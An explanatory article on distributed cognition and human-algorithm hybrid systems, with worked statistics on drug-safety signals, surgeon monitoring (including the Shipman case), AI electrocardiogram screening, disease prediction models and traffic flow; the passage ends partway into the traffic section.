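# Distributed cognition between people and machines in healthcare and traffic management

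## Why people and machines together can see what no individual can

Distributed cognition is the view that people often remember, calculate and decide as parts of a larger system of people and tools, and that researchers should study that system as a whole. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the view in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly by watching sailors navigate. Researchers have since applied it to cockpits, air traffic control and hospitals, where decisions draw on more information than any one person holds.

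Hospitals and traffic authorities also keep millions of records, and some patterns appear only when someone combines them. A pattern that no single record shows is called an emergent pattern. It can be a side effect of a common drug, or a run of crashes that happen only when rain, darkness and heavy lorries coincide at a certain kind of junction. It usually takes software to find such a pattern and a doctor, controller or engineer to act on it. People and algorithms that jointly produce a decision form a hybrid system.

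### How a navigation team finds its position

One sailor can navigate alone for most of a voyage. Near land, where a large ship has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations may be more than any individual can manage, so a team takes over (Seifert and Hutchins, *Learning from Error*). In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) set out to explain how such a team worked on the bridge of a US Navy ship, rather than how any one sailor's mind worked.

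*Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the routine aboard the ship, a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, as it passes through San Diego harbour. Up to ten people take part, and they usually repeat the cycle every three minutes. On a signal over the intercom, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, use sights with compass scales to read the bearings (directions in degrees) of three landmarks the team has already chosen. They report the bearings over the intercom. A recorder on the bridge logs them and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart with a tool like a protractor. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, and the ship is inside it. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise the work and pass orders to the helm.

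It is hard to say which of these people worked out the ship's position. The sailors at the sights supplied numbers, and the plotter, who had not looked at the landmarks, turned them into lines on a chart, which made trigonometry unnecessary. The philosopher of science Giere writes in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* that no one person could carry out all the tasks in the time available, and that only the navigator and perhaps the assistant know the result until they announce it. *Learning to navigate* (Hutchins, 1993) describes such results as joint accomplishments, "not attributable to any individual".

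The team is also more reliable than its members. Two lines are enough to fix a position, and the third serves as a check, because a mistake in any bearing enlarges the triangle the lines form, which the plotter can see at a glance. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of individual error on the ships they studied, but the teams caught and corrected almost all of the errors before they left the bridge. Part of the reason is that sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to processing them, so whoever receives a bad bearing has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. This evidence comes from close observation and recordings of real voyages rather than an experiment, so it shows how the checking works but not how much each part contributes.

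While a large ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of navigational equipment. The team tried one arrangement after another, rather chaotically, before settling into a new and stable division of labour. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that much of this division arose without planning, as individuals adjusted to the work their neighbours passed them, and that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did.

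### People and technology as one joint system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods came to a similar view from industrial control rooms. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, researchers had to ask how trained operators, surrounded by instruments, could be so confused about what was happening inside the reactor. In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) point out that earlier work on people and machines had dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side. They proposed treating people and technology as one joint cognitive system that pursues a goal and that an engineer can design and test as a unit. *Joint Cognitive Systems* (Hollnagel and Woods, 2005) applies the idea to anything from one person with one machine to a whole organisation, which would include a hospital or a traffic authority.

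Woods's 1985 paper *Cognitive Technologies* illustrates bad design with an imaginary computer consultant, modelled on the expert systems of the day. The user enters the data the program asks for, receives a solution, and accepts or rejects it. Because the user is responsible for the outcome but has no part in the reasoning, they may end up rejecting the machine's advice out of habit, or always accepting it for fear of overriding it wrongly. Woods concluded that the user and machine together may perform no better than the machine alone, and possibly worse. He argued that the pair should outperform what either could achieve alone, a condition now known as complementarity.

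Sailors can diagnose each other's mistakes because their experience overlaps. The plotter, for example, has taken bearings. No doctor has ever done the job of a statistical model that weighs two hundred variables, so designers have to replace that overlap with something else.

### Why patterns escape individuals

Skilled, attentive people can miss a pattern, often because they have seen too few cases. A doctor who sees a disease twice in a career cannot learn from experience how it usually begins. Sometimes there are plenty of cases, but they are spread across different places. If a faulty batch of a device harms one patient in each of forty hospitals, each hospital sees only one case and can mistake it for bad luck.

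Even somebody with many cases can miss a small effect, because ordinary variation from year to year swamps it. Other patterns involve too many variables at once. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient or a stretch of road give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million complete combinations. Some patterns also change too fast for one person to follow. A driver at the back of a growing queue sees brake lights, and a controller sees a few camera pictures, but by the time they have compared notes the queue has moved. Similarly, one sailor could take all the bearings and plot them, but the ship would have moved before the sailor finished.

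Pooling records helps people detect patterns when cases are few or scattered, or when the effect is small. It doesn't help them detect a traffic queue that forms in two minutes, which requires sensors and automatic processing on the spot. Finding patterns that involve many variables requires computation, but anyone who searches a million combinations will find some that look striking by chance.

### A worked example

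Suppose a drug raises a patient's yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug should expect 1.5 heart attacks a year instead of 1, but the actual count varies by chance much more than that. If the drug were harmless, the doctor would still see two or more heart attacks in about 26% of years. With the harmful drug, the doctor would see two or more in about 44% of years and none in about 22%. No count the doctor is at all likely to see would show whether the drug raises the risk.

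Now compare 100,000 users with 100,000 non-users. The expected counts are about 1,500 and 1,000, a gap of 500. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, a statistician works out its standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically stray from its expected value by luck alone:

√(100,000 × 0.015 × 0.985 + 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 50

The gap is ten standard errors wide, and luck practically never does that.

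The drug is the same in both comparisons, but the gap grows in proportion to the number of patients, while its standard error grows only with the square root of that number. A hundred times as many patients therefore make the gap ten times as large relative to its standard error. With 100 people in each group, the expected gap is about a third of a standard error, and with 10,000 it is a little over three. A study needs roughly 7,700 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The doctor with 100 patients would take 77 years to observe that many users.

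If the drug really is the cause, 100,000 users suffer 500 extra heart attacks a year, and each of a thousand doctors with 100 of these patients sees an average of half an extra heart attack a year. A gap of ten standard errors between users and non-users rules out chance, but not other explanations. People who take a drug differ from people who don't, often in the illness that led to the prescription, and that difference could produce the same gap.

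### What an alert is worth

Once somebody has found a pattern, the doctor or controller usually sees it as an alert about one patient or one stretch of road. Four measures describe how far to trust that alert. For example, among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have some condition, a test might flag 90 of the 100 with the condition and 495 of the 9,900 without it.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
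|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that have the condition, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here only 90 of 585, or about 15%.

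So more than five in six of the test's alarms are false, even though it detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags only 5% of healthy ones. This happens because the condition is rare. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the healthy group is more people than 90% of the sick group. On a ward where 10% of patients have the condition, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 67%. Traffic monitoring has the same problem, since most minutes on most roads pass without a crash.

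The value of an alert depends on where the test is used and who receives the alert, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Woods reports analyses that treat an automated monitor and a person as two decision makers in series. The pair's performance depended mainly on how readily the monitor raised an alarm and how busy the person was. Even a sensitive monitor lost much of its value as evidence if it was biased towards or against reporting an event.

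### The case for hybrid systems and an objection to it

The drug example is the best argument for hybrid systems. The doctor could not find the drug's effect with any amount of training, talent or attention, because those 100 patients do not provide the necessary information. Finding it requires combining more records than anyone could read.

Nurses in an emergency department see a patient far more often during a shift than doctors do, so they are more likely to notice a subtle change or hear a telling detail from the family, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). An algorithm that works from the patient's record lacks this information until someone enters it. Nor does a rate across 100,000 users of a drug settle whether a particular patient, with a particular history, should stop taking it. People and algorithms each lack something they can't gain by getting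 better at their own job, and where they make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) adopts a definition of hybrid intelligence in which people and AI achieve more together than they would separately and keep improving by learning from each other.

That strongly supports building such systems, but it doesn't give much reason to assume they work. Hutchins warns that a group does not always do better than one person, and when he simulated groups of communicating networks, more communication did not always help.

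Another worry is whether such a system should be called "cognitive". If "the system" has discovered that the drug is harmful, it is unclear who knows this. The analyst who ran the comparison may never have met a patient, and the doctor may see only a coloured box on a screen. One could call the arrangement a cognitive success even though nobody in it understands why the box appeared or thinks of the resulting decision as their own. Hemmatian and colleagues mention a practical version of this problem, the diagnostic blind spots that arise when a clinical team is wrong about which judgments belong to a person and which to a machine. When harm follows, this confusion can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

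Some philosophers who like the theory share part of this worry. Brown, in *Science as socially distributed cognition*, distinguishes two readings of it. On the cautious reading, it is useful to call some group activities cognitive, but agency stays with individuals. Hutchins's own statements support a more radical reading. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, notes that the theory moves the focus of cognitive science from the organism to the whole socio-technical system. Even philosophers who accept that thinking can extend beyond the skull may not want to go that far. Giere takes the cautious side. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), he accepts that cognition can be distributed over people and instruments but denies that this requires a distributed mind or consciousness. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006), he argues that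 the humans are the only agents in such a system.

Studying people and their instruments as one system shows where information gets lost, which a study of individuals tends to miss. Seifert and Hutchins describe how sailors taking bearings on landmarks often worked as "meter readers". The sailors reported three digits without thinking of them as a direction, so they passed on numbers they could have recognised as impossible had they pictured where the landmark lay. Such a sailor looks careless when studied alone, but the instrument displays only part of the compass and the job never requires the rest. Seifert and Hutchins suggest displaying the full circle, but add that someone who knows roughly what to expect may then read the expected number off the scale.

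A hospital nurse may notice something important when examining a newly arrived patient but not tell a colleague or enter it in the record. This can happen even when the nurse and the doctor are both highly skilled. AHRQ uses this case as an example of distributed cognition failing to occur, and lists communication breakdowns among the top system-related causes of diagnostic error.

A unit of analysis this wide needs a boundary, or it will include even the power station. Giere includes a component if it affects the specific quality of the output, and excludes it if it merely allows there to be an output. By that test, the clerk who codes diagnoses belongs to the system that detects a drug's side effects, but the electricity supply does not. The cautious reading seems better for a hospital or a traffic authority, because it lets the organisation trace information from one component to the next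 while still requiring it to say which person understands the result and which person decides.

Most of the evidence for this benefit in medicine is descriptive. *A scoping review of distributed cognition in acute care clinical decision-making* covers 37 studies, 18 of them in intensive care units, and 30 of the 37 relied on qualitative methods such as observation and interviews. Such studies are good at finding where information is lost between one person and the next, but poorly suited to measuring how many patients would benefit from preventing that loss.

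## Finding patterns in health data

Comparing heart attacks among 100,000 users of a drug and 100,000 non-users requires knowing who took the drug and what happened to each person. Regulators often know neither and instead have reports in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer describes someone who took a drug and then fell ill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it has about 24 million of these reports, going back to 1969. In 2026 the FDA began merging them with its records on vaccines, devices and other products in a new Adverse Event Monitoring System.

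Each report gives one person's opinion, which nobody has medically confirmed, and the FDA warns that many reports are incomplete or duplicates. But the reports cover every drug on the US market, and nobody has to design a study to collect them.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Since the database doesn't show how many people took a drug without trouble, analysts compare the reports on that drug with reports on other drugs. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 reports on one drug name a particular event, such as liver failure, compared with 500 of the 99,000 reports on all other drugs.

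| | Name the event | Name other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 98,500 | 99,000 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds that a report on this drug names the event by the same odds for all other drugs:

(a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (40/960) ÷ (500/98,500) ≈ 8.2

To see how much of this could be luck, an analyst works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is about 2.105. Its standard error is

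√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/500 + 1/98,500) ≈ 0.167

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 2.105 and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 5.9 to 11.4. The 1/40 makes up nearly nine tenths of the sum under the square root, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many reports name both the drug and the event.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common first-pass screen, which treats a combination of drug and event as worth investigating if there are at least three reports and the bottom of the interval is above 1. Clinicians should then read the individual reports and ask whether the drug plausibly caused the event.

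The ratio compares numbers of reports, so 8.2 doesn't mean that the drug makes the event eight times as likely. If twice as many people took the drug and suffered at the same rate, both numbers in the top row would double and the ratio would stay the same. If a newspaper story about the drug tripled the number of people reporting the event, the ratio would rise to 24.6 even though the drug had harmed no more people. Cutroneo and colleagues call this notoriety bias. If some other drug were notorious for the same event and brought in another 1,500 reports of it, the ratio for the first drug would fall to about 2.1.

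Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, show how hard it is to interpret real ratios. *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* (2026) analysed FDA reports from 2004 to 2024 for events involving high blood sugar. The reporting odds ratio was 6.11 for atorvastatin, 2.44 for rosuvastatin and 0.75 for pravastatin. Chance can't explain the atorvastatin ratio, which is based on 5,236 relevant reports and has an interval of 5.94 to 6.29. But publicity and differences between the patients who receive each drug could explain part of it. The FDA says its reports are less useful for comparing drugs of the same class. The ratio of 0.75 doesn't show that pravastatin protects against high blood sugar either, since doctors may have been less likely to report the problem in patients taking it.

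The method works best for events that are rare and usually due to a drug, such as torsades de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. It is much worse at detecting common events. It might well miss a drug that made heart attacks somewhat more common, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the drug and so may never file a report. Insurance claims or hospital records are better for detecting such an effect, because they include heart attacks whether or not anybody blamed a drug.

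Running the calculation is also very easy, which has become a problem. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) found 5.6 times as many papers using the FDA's drug reports in 2025 as in 2022, while genomics papers, their point of comparison, grew 1.4-fold. The titles of the papers using the drug reports had also become more alike. Spick and colleagues suspect that AI tools and businesses selling ready-made papers account for much of the growth. A regulator or hospital that finds a published reporting odds ratio for a drug it uses should want to know how many other combinations the researchers tried.

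### Paroxetine and pravastatin

Pairs of drugs are harder to study than single drugs. A thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, so most pairs have few reports or none. Also, a doctor who doesn't know that two drugs interact is unlikely to report an interaction.

Nick Tatonetti, then a graduate student at Stanford, worked on this problem with Russ Altman and others. Stanford Medicine's *Dangerous side effect of common drug combination discovered by data mining* (2011) describes how they worked around the shortage of direct reports. They took single drugs already known to disturb blood sugar and listed the other complaints, such as fever and fatigue, that people taking them reported. They then looked for the same pattern of complaints in reports on people taking pairs of drugs, neither known to affect blood sugar.

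Four drug pairs matched, and the team concentrated on the most widely used, the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) and pravastatin (sold as Pravachol). The researchers estimated that 500,000 to a million Americans were taking both. No report in the database on a patient taking both drugs directly mentioned high blood sugar, so a search for that complaint would have found nothing.

The team then analysed electronic records from Stanford, Vanderbilt and Harvard-affiliated hospitals. After people began taking both drugs, average blood glucose rose by 19 milligrams per decilitre in 135 people without diabetes and by 48 in 104 people with diabetes. For scale, doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 126 on two occasions, although the hospital measurements weren't necessarily taken after fasting. A rise after treatment could have other causes, so a comparison with people on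 only one of the drugs is more informative. At one of the hospital groups, according to Psychiatric News, the researchers compared 109 patients on the combination with 632 on pravastatin and 780 on paroxetine, and glucose rose significantly more in those taking both.

Finally, they gave the drugs to mice that a high-fat diet had made pre-diabetic. Neither drug alone raised the animals' fasting glucose, but three weeks on both raised it from about 128 to 193. Tatonetti told Psychiatric News that the work had taken just under two months from first search to draft paper, partly because most of the data already existed.

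Later studies of patients have been less encouraging. One compared 65 people on paroxetine and pravastatin with about 2,000 on other pairings of a statin and an antidepressant of the same type, and found no significant difference in blood glucose. The first group was small, and the comparison would miss any effect that the other pairings shared. GSK, which sold paroxetine as Paxil, did a much larger study, *Type II Diabetes Mellitus in Patients Exposed to Pravastatin and Paroxetine*. It used two US insurance databases that together included more than 700,000 new users of one drug or the other. People on both drugs developed diabetes at 1.05 times the rate of people on pravastatin alone in one database and 0.94 times in the other.

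GSK's study is good evidence against a large rise in new cases of diabetes, at least over its short follow-up. But it excluded anyone who already had diabetes or impaired glucose tolerance, and the Stanford team saw the biggest rise in blood glucose in people with diabetes. In a separate experiment on diabetic rats, giving the two drugs together raised the concentration of both in the blood and worsened glucose control. So the original finding may well hold for people with diabetes, though nobody seems to have repeated it in a large study of such patients. A doctor who prescribes both drugs to someone with diabetes could reasonably check their glucose afterwards, as the test costs little. There is much less reason to worry about other patients.

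### Watching results as they accumulate

A regulator can pool reports on a drug because thousands of doctors prescribe it. But when one surgeon or hospital starts to do badly, the evidence has to come from the order and number of their own results.

The oldest tool for finding patterns in health data is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. It plots results against limits that show how far they would normally vary. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* applies it to medicine, including the excess deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol. Variation inside the limits has what Shewhart called a common cause. It comes from the process as a whole, so singling out one doctor for it would be a mistake. A point outside the limits suggests a special cause that somebody should look for.

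Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. A statistician who tests a surgeon's results once at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but testing them ten times as they accumulate raises that to about 19%. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which lets someone test the results after every case and still keep the error rate fixed.

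The test compares two hypotheses. In surgery these might be that patients are dying at the expected rate, and that their odds of dying are R times higher, where R is often 2. Each patient adds a score to a running total. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives the formula, in which p is the risk of death that a statistical model predicts for that patient from age, illness and so on:

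- if the patient survives, the score is log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]
- if the patient dies, the score is log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

With R = 2, the scores come out like this.

| Predicted risk of death | Score for a survival | Score for a death |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.020 | +0.673 |
| 10% | −0.095 | +0.598 |
| 50% | −0.405 | +0.288 |

Losing a patient who was very likely to live counts more against a surgeon than losing one who had an even chance, and saving a very sick patient earns more credit than saving a healthier one. A surgeon therefore doesn't suffer for taking on difficult cases, provided the predicted risks are right.

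*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. It allowed a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a hospital and a 10% chance of missing one where the odds of death had doubled. Wald's formula then sets the alarm at log(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. The test clears the hospital if the total falls to log(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. If every patient had a predicted risk of 10%, a hundred patients at doubled odds would raise the total by about 3 on average, and a hundred at normal odds would lower it by about 2.6. Five deaths in a row at that risk would also set off the alarm.

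The test flagged six of the 83 yearly hospital records, from three hospitals. The state's public reports had identified five, from two hospitals. The results agree closely, but the public reports are themselves a statistical judgment about deaths after the same operation, so they can't confirm that the hospitals on either list gave worse care.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the same scores with one change. The total can never fall below zero:

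new total = max(0, old total + score)

That floor stops a surgeon with 300 good results from building up so much credit that a sudden decline might go unnoticed for months. The chart instead responds almost as quickly as if the surgeon had just started. The disadvantage is that monitoring never ends, so even an excellent surgeon will eventually set off a false alarm. Users therefore choose the threshold based on how many patients a good surgeon would treat, on average, before a false alarm.

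### Harold Shipman

In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry later identified 215 victims over more than two decades, many of them elderly women who had seemed fairly well. Each death on its own looked like that of an old person. An obvious question was whether anyone could have seen the pattern in the numbers.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, retrospectively applied the sequential test to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on which death records were used and which doctors were used to calculate the expected number. Police arrested him in September 1998, so the warning would have come either 13 years or about one year earlier. The researchers also examined children's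 heart surgery in Bristol, where an alarm could have followed the publication of a national register of operations in 1991, and a group of adult heart surgeons in London, whose results did not differ significantly from what was expected.

These results are retrospective, and the analysts knew whom to look at, which a health service monitoring every doctor would not. Suppose it had 30,000 family doctors, only one of them a murderer. If the innocent doctors' death rates differed from the average only by luck, and the chance of missing a doubled death rate stayed at 10%, the number of false alarms would depend on the threshold as follows.

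| Chance of flagging an innocent doctor | Alarm threshold | Innocent doctors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 6.8 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 9.1 | 3 |

The strictest of these thresholds looks manageable, but it is about three times as high as the most lenient one, so more patients would die before the total reached it. Even at that threshold, three of the four doctors it flagged would be innocent.

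The true number of false alarms would be higher, since death rates among doctors' patients differ for reasons besides luck and murder. A doctor who looks after several nursing homes will lose many patients. So will one who helps people to die at home rather than in hospital, if the records attribute hospital deaths to someone else. Adjusting for age removes only some of this variation.

A health service that wants to monitor doctors this way needs dated outcomes for every patient, a reliable link from each patient to the responsible doctor, and a believable prediction of what should have happened. The prediction is vulnerable when the doctor supplies the records behind it. Shipman altered patients' notes to fit the causes of death he had given, and false entries that made a patient look sicker would have raised the predicted risk and lowered the score for the death. An alarm can justify looking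 at a doctor's cases, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is murder, poor care, having patients in a nursing home, or a bad model. Treating it as an accusation would do a lot of harm to good doctors.

### Reading a weak heart from an electrocardiogram

Comparing reports and counting deaths both require someone to decide in advance what to count, but sometimes nobody knows what to look for. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and takes a few minutes. Doctors have long used it to detect abnormal rhythms and signs of a heart attack, but they could not reliably tell from it how strongly the heart pumps.

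Doctors normally use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to measure the ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. The scan takes time and needs a trained operator. A value of 50% or less counts as low in the trials below. Many people with a low ejection fraction have no symptoms yet, so nobody orders the scan for them.

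Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in the United States had both an electrocardiogram and a heart scan on file for tens of thousands of patients. They used these records to train a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network took in the electrocardiogram as a series of voltages and produced a probability that the patient's ejection fraction was low. The correct answer for each patient, called the label, came from the scan.

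Training starts with arbitrary weights, so the first predictions are useless. For each patient, the software calculates a penalty, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the scan shows a weak heart, the penalty is 1.61 when the network's probability was 0.2 and 0.22 when it was 0.8. The software works out which small change in each weight would reduce the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The researchers then measure accuracy on patients whose records were not used in training.

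In 2019 the Mayo team reported that its network detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with 86% sensitivity and 86% specificity in about 53,000 patients whose records had been kept out of training. No doctor had given the network a rule for identifying these patients, and nobody could work one out from its weights afterwards. In that sense the pattern is emergent. Each prediction uses a single patient's electrocardiogram, but finding the pattern took the combined records of thousands of patients.

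The labels come only from people who have had a scan, and doctors order scans for patients they are already worried about. A network trained on these patients may behave differently on the healthier people it would screen, which is one reason to run a trial.

The EAGLE trial, which ran from August 2019 to March 2020, used an algorithm to screen more than 22,000 adults with no known heart failure for low ejection fraction. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the algorithm analysed every patient's electrocardiogram, but only clinicians in the randomly chosen intervention teams received the results, and they could decide whether to order a scan. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that these clinicians got an email suggesting a scan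 when a result was positive.

Within 90 days, clinicians who had the results newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of their patients, against 1.6% in the comparison group, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Among patients with a positive result, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. The two groups used about the same number of scans overall, so the benefit came mostly from scanning patients who were more likely to need it.

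Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a newer randomised trial than EAGLE among hospital inpatients in Taiwan, described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026), a review of both trials, reports that the algorithm again led to more diagnoses, this time because alerts made doctors on wards outside cardiology more likely to call in a heart specialist for high-risk patients. The scans that followed found more disease, though the number of scans did not increase. According to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026), other researchers have tried such algorithms on emergency patients who are short of breath, to help decide who needs a scan first.

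Two randomised trials in different settings are strong evidence that this kind of screening finds weak hearts that doctors would otherwise miss, at least for a while. According to the review, neither trial was designed to test whether patients live longer or stay out of hospital. A benefit is plausible because effective drugs exist for many people with a low ejection fraction, but it might be small because some of these patients would soon have been diagnosed anyway. In place of trial data on these outcomes, the cost-effectiveness study uses a simulation of patients' remaining lives, which is useful for planning but depends on assumptions about how much early treatment helps.

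### Predicting a thousand diseases at once

Networks of this kind are usually built to answer one question each. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to predict nearly all diseases together. Their model, Delphi-2M, is a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word from the words before it. Delphi-2M instead predicts a person's next diagnosis from their earlier diagnoses, age, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking.

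The model's training data needs no separate labelling, because the next diagnosis in each record serves as the right answer. Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large research project that follows volunteers' health, and kept back another 100,639 to check it. It has 2.2 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model. They found that a bigger model wouldn't have helped much with this amount of data.

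Unlike with words, the time between diagnoses matters, so the model gives a rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. If someone's yearly rates were 0.03 for diabetes, 0.02 for a heart attack and 0.05 for everything else, the total would be 0.10. The average wait for the next event would be 1/0.10, or ten years, and the chance that it would be diabetes would be 0.03/0.10, or 30%. The researchers can simulate the rest of a life by drawing an event and a waiting time at random from these rates, adding the event to the record and repeating.

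They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to get a disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model couldn't score higher simply by predicting more illness in older people.

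| Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Held-back UK participants, next diagnosis | 0.76 |
| The same, predicting ten years ahead | 0.70 |
| UK participants followed into a later period | 0.69 |
| Danish national registers, without retraining | 0.67 |

The Danish result is the most impressive of these. It covers 1.93 million people in another health system, and accuracy was almost as high as in the later UK test even though the Danish registers had no data on smoking, drinking or weight. Many of the patterns in the British records must hold in Denmark too.

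An AUC of 0.67 is still modest for decisions about individual patients. In simulations from age 60, about 17% of the diagnoses predicted for the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. Twenty years into the simulations, fewer than 14% were correct. The model predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, but it predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test.

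Delphi-2M could help by noticing combinations of diagnoses that no existing risk score covers. In one participant, a series of digestive diagnoses had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold shortly before doctors found the cancer. If the usual risk at that age were 1 in 2,000 a year, 19 times that would still be just under 1% a year. Whether that justifies a scan depends on what the scan costs and how often its results are misleading.

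Some of the patterns the model learned reflect how records were kept. UK Biobank has hospital records for some people and periods but not others. Doctors diagnose septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, almost entirely in hospital, and the model's predicted rate of it was eight times higher for people with any other hospital diagnosis on file. Part of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but part only reflects whose hospital records the researchers had. The volunteers were also wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population. Because they had to be alive to join, usually between the ages of 40 and 70, the data contain no deaths before recruitment.

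Shmatko and colleagues warn against interpreting the links between diagnoses as causes that a doctor could change. For example, digestive trouble may raise the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer because an undiagnosed tumour is causing the digestive trouble. Relieving the digestive trouble would then not treat the tumour.

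## Finding patterns in road traffic data

Some traffic patterns last only minutes, such as a motorway jam that forms for no visible reason and then dissolves. Others repeat every day for years, such as a traffic light turning red just as most cars reach it. A traffic authority can find both by combining observations of many vehicles, but the information it misses depends on the type of sensor.

### What each kind of sensor measures

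The usual fixed sensor is the loop detector, a coil of wire under the road surface that responds to the metal of a passing car. It counts nearly every vehicle that crosses it, and a pair of loops also measures speed. It does not record how long a car waited further back or where it went next. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Urban Traffic Management* (2014) notes that fixed sensors can be precise but are expensive to install and maintain. *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (Wang, Jerome and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States has more than 320,000 junctions with traffic lights, and that many of them have no detectors.

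Cameras can follow every vehicle in view. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, 276 cameras on tall roadside poles cover 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of motorway. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes how software finds the vehicles in the video and joins the sightings of each one into a continuous track. Cameras can also count pedestrians and cyclists. But the Nashville system needed about 65 cameras per mile, which few authorities could afford across a whole city.

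Phones and internet-connected cars report their positions. They cover almost every road without roadside equipment, and their tracks show where each car stopped, for how long, and which way it turned. But they make up a small and usually unknown share of the traffic. When 30 tracked cars cross a junction in an hour, the total is 600 if 5% of cars are tracked and 300 if 10% are. Speed is easier to estimate. *Cooperative Vehicular Traffic Monitoring in Realistic Low Penetration Scenarios* found that estimates of average speed hardly depended on the share of equipped vehicles, while counts and densities were usable only where researchers could predict that share.

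### Why a crowded road carries fewer cars

Density is the number of vehicles on each kilometre of lane, and flow is the number that pass a fixed point each hour. They are related by

flow = density × speed

If there are 10 cars on every kilometre and they travel at 100 km/h, then 100 km of traffic passes a roadside observer in an hour, which is 1,000 cars.

On a quiet road, extra cars increase the flow because they hardly slow anyone down. Eventually the cars are as close together as drivers will accept at that speed, and adding more forces everyone to slow down. Beyond this point, called the critical density, the flow falls.

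A simple model shows why. Suppose each car takes up 7.5 metres when stationary, including the space in front of it, and drivers also leave a gap of 1.5 seconds. The time between one car passing a point and the next is then

1.5 + 7.5 / speed

in seconds, with speed in metres per second. At 100 km/h this is 1.8 seconds. At 10 km/h it is 4.2 seconds, because a car that slow needs 2.7 seconds just to cover its own 7.5 metres.

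| Density (cars per km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20.3 | 100 | 2,030 |
| 35.3 | 50 | 1,760 |
| 63.2 | 20 | 1,260 |
| 85.7 | 10 | 860 |
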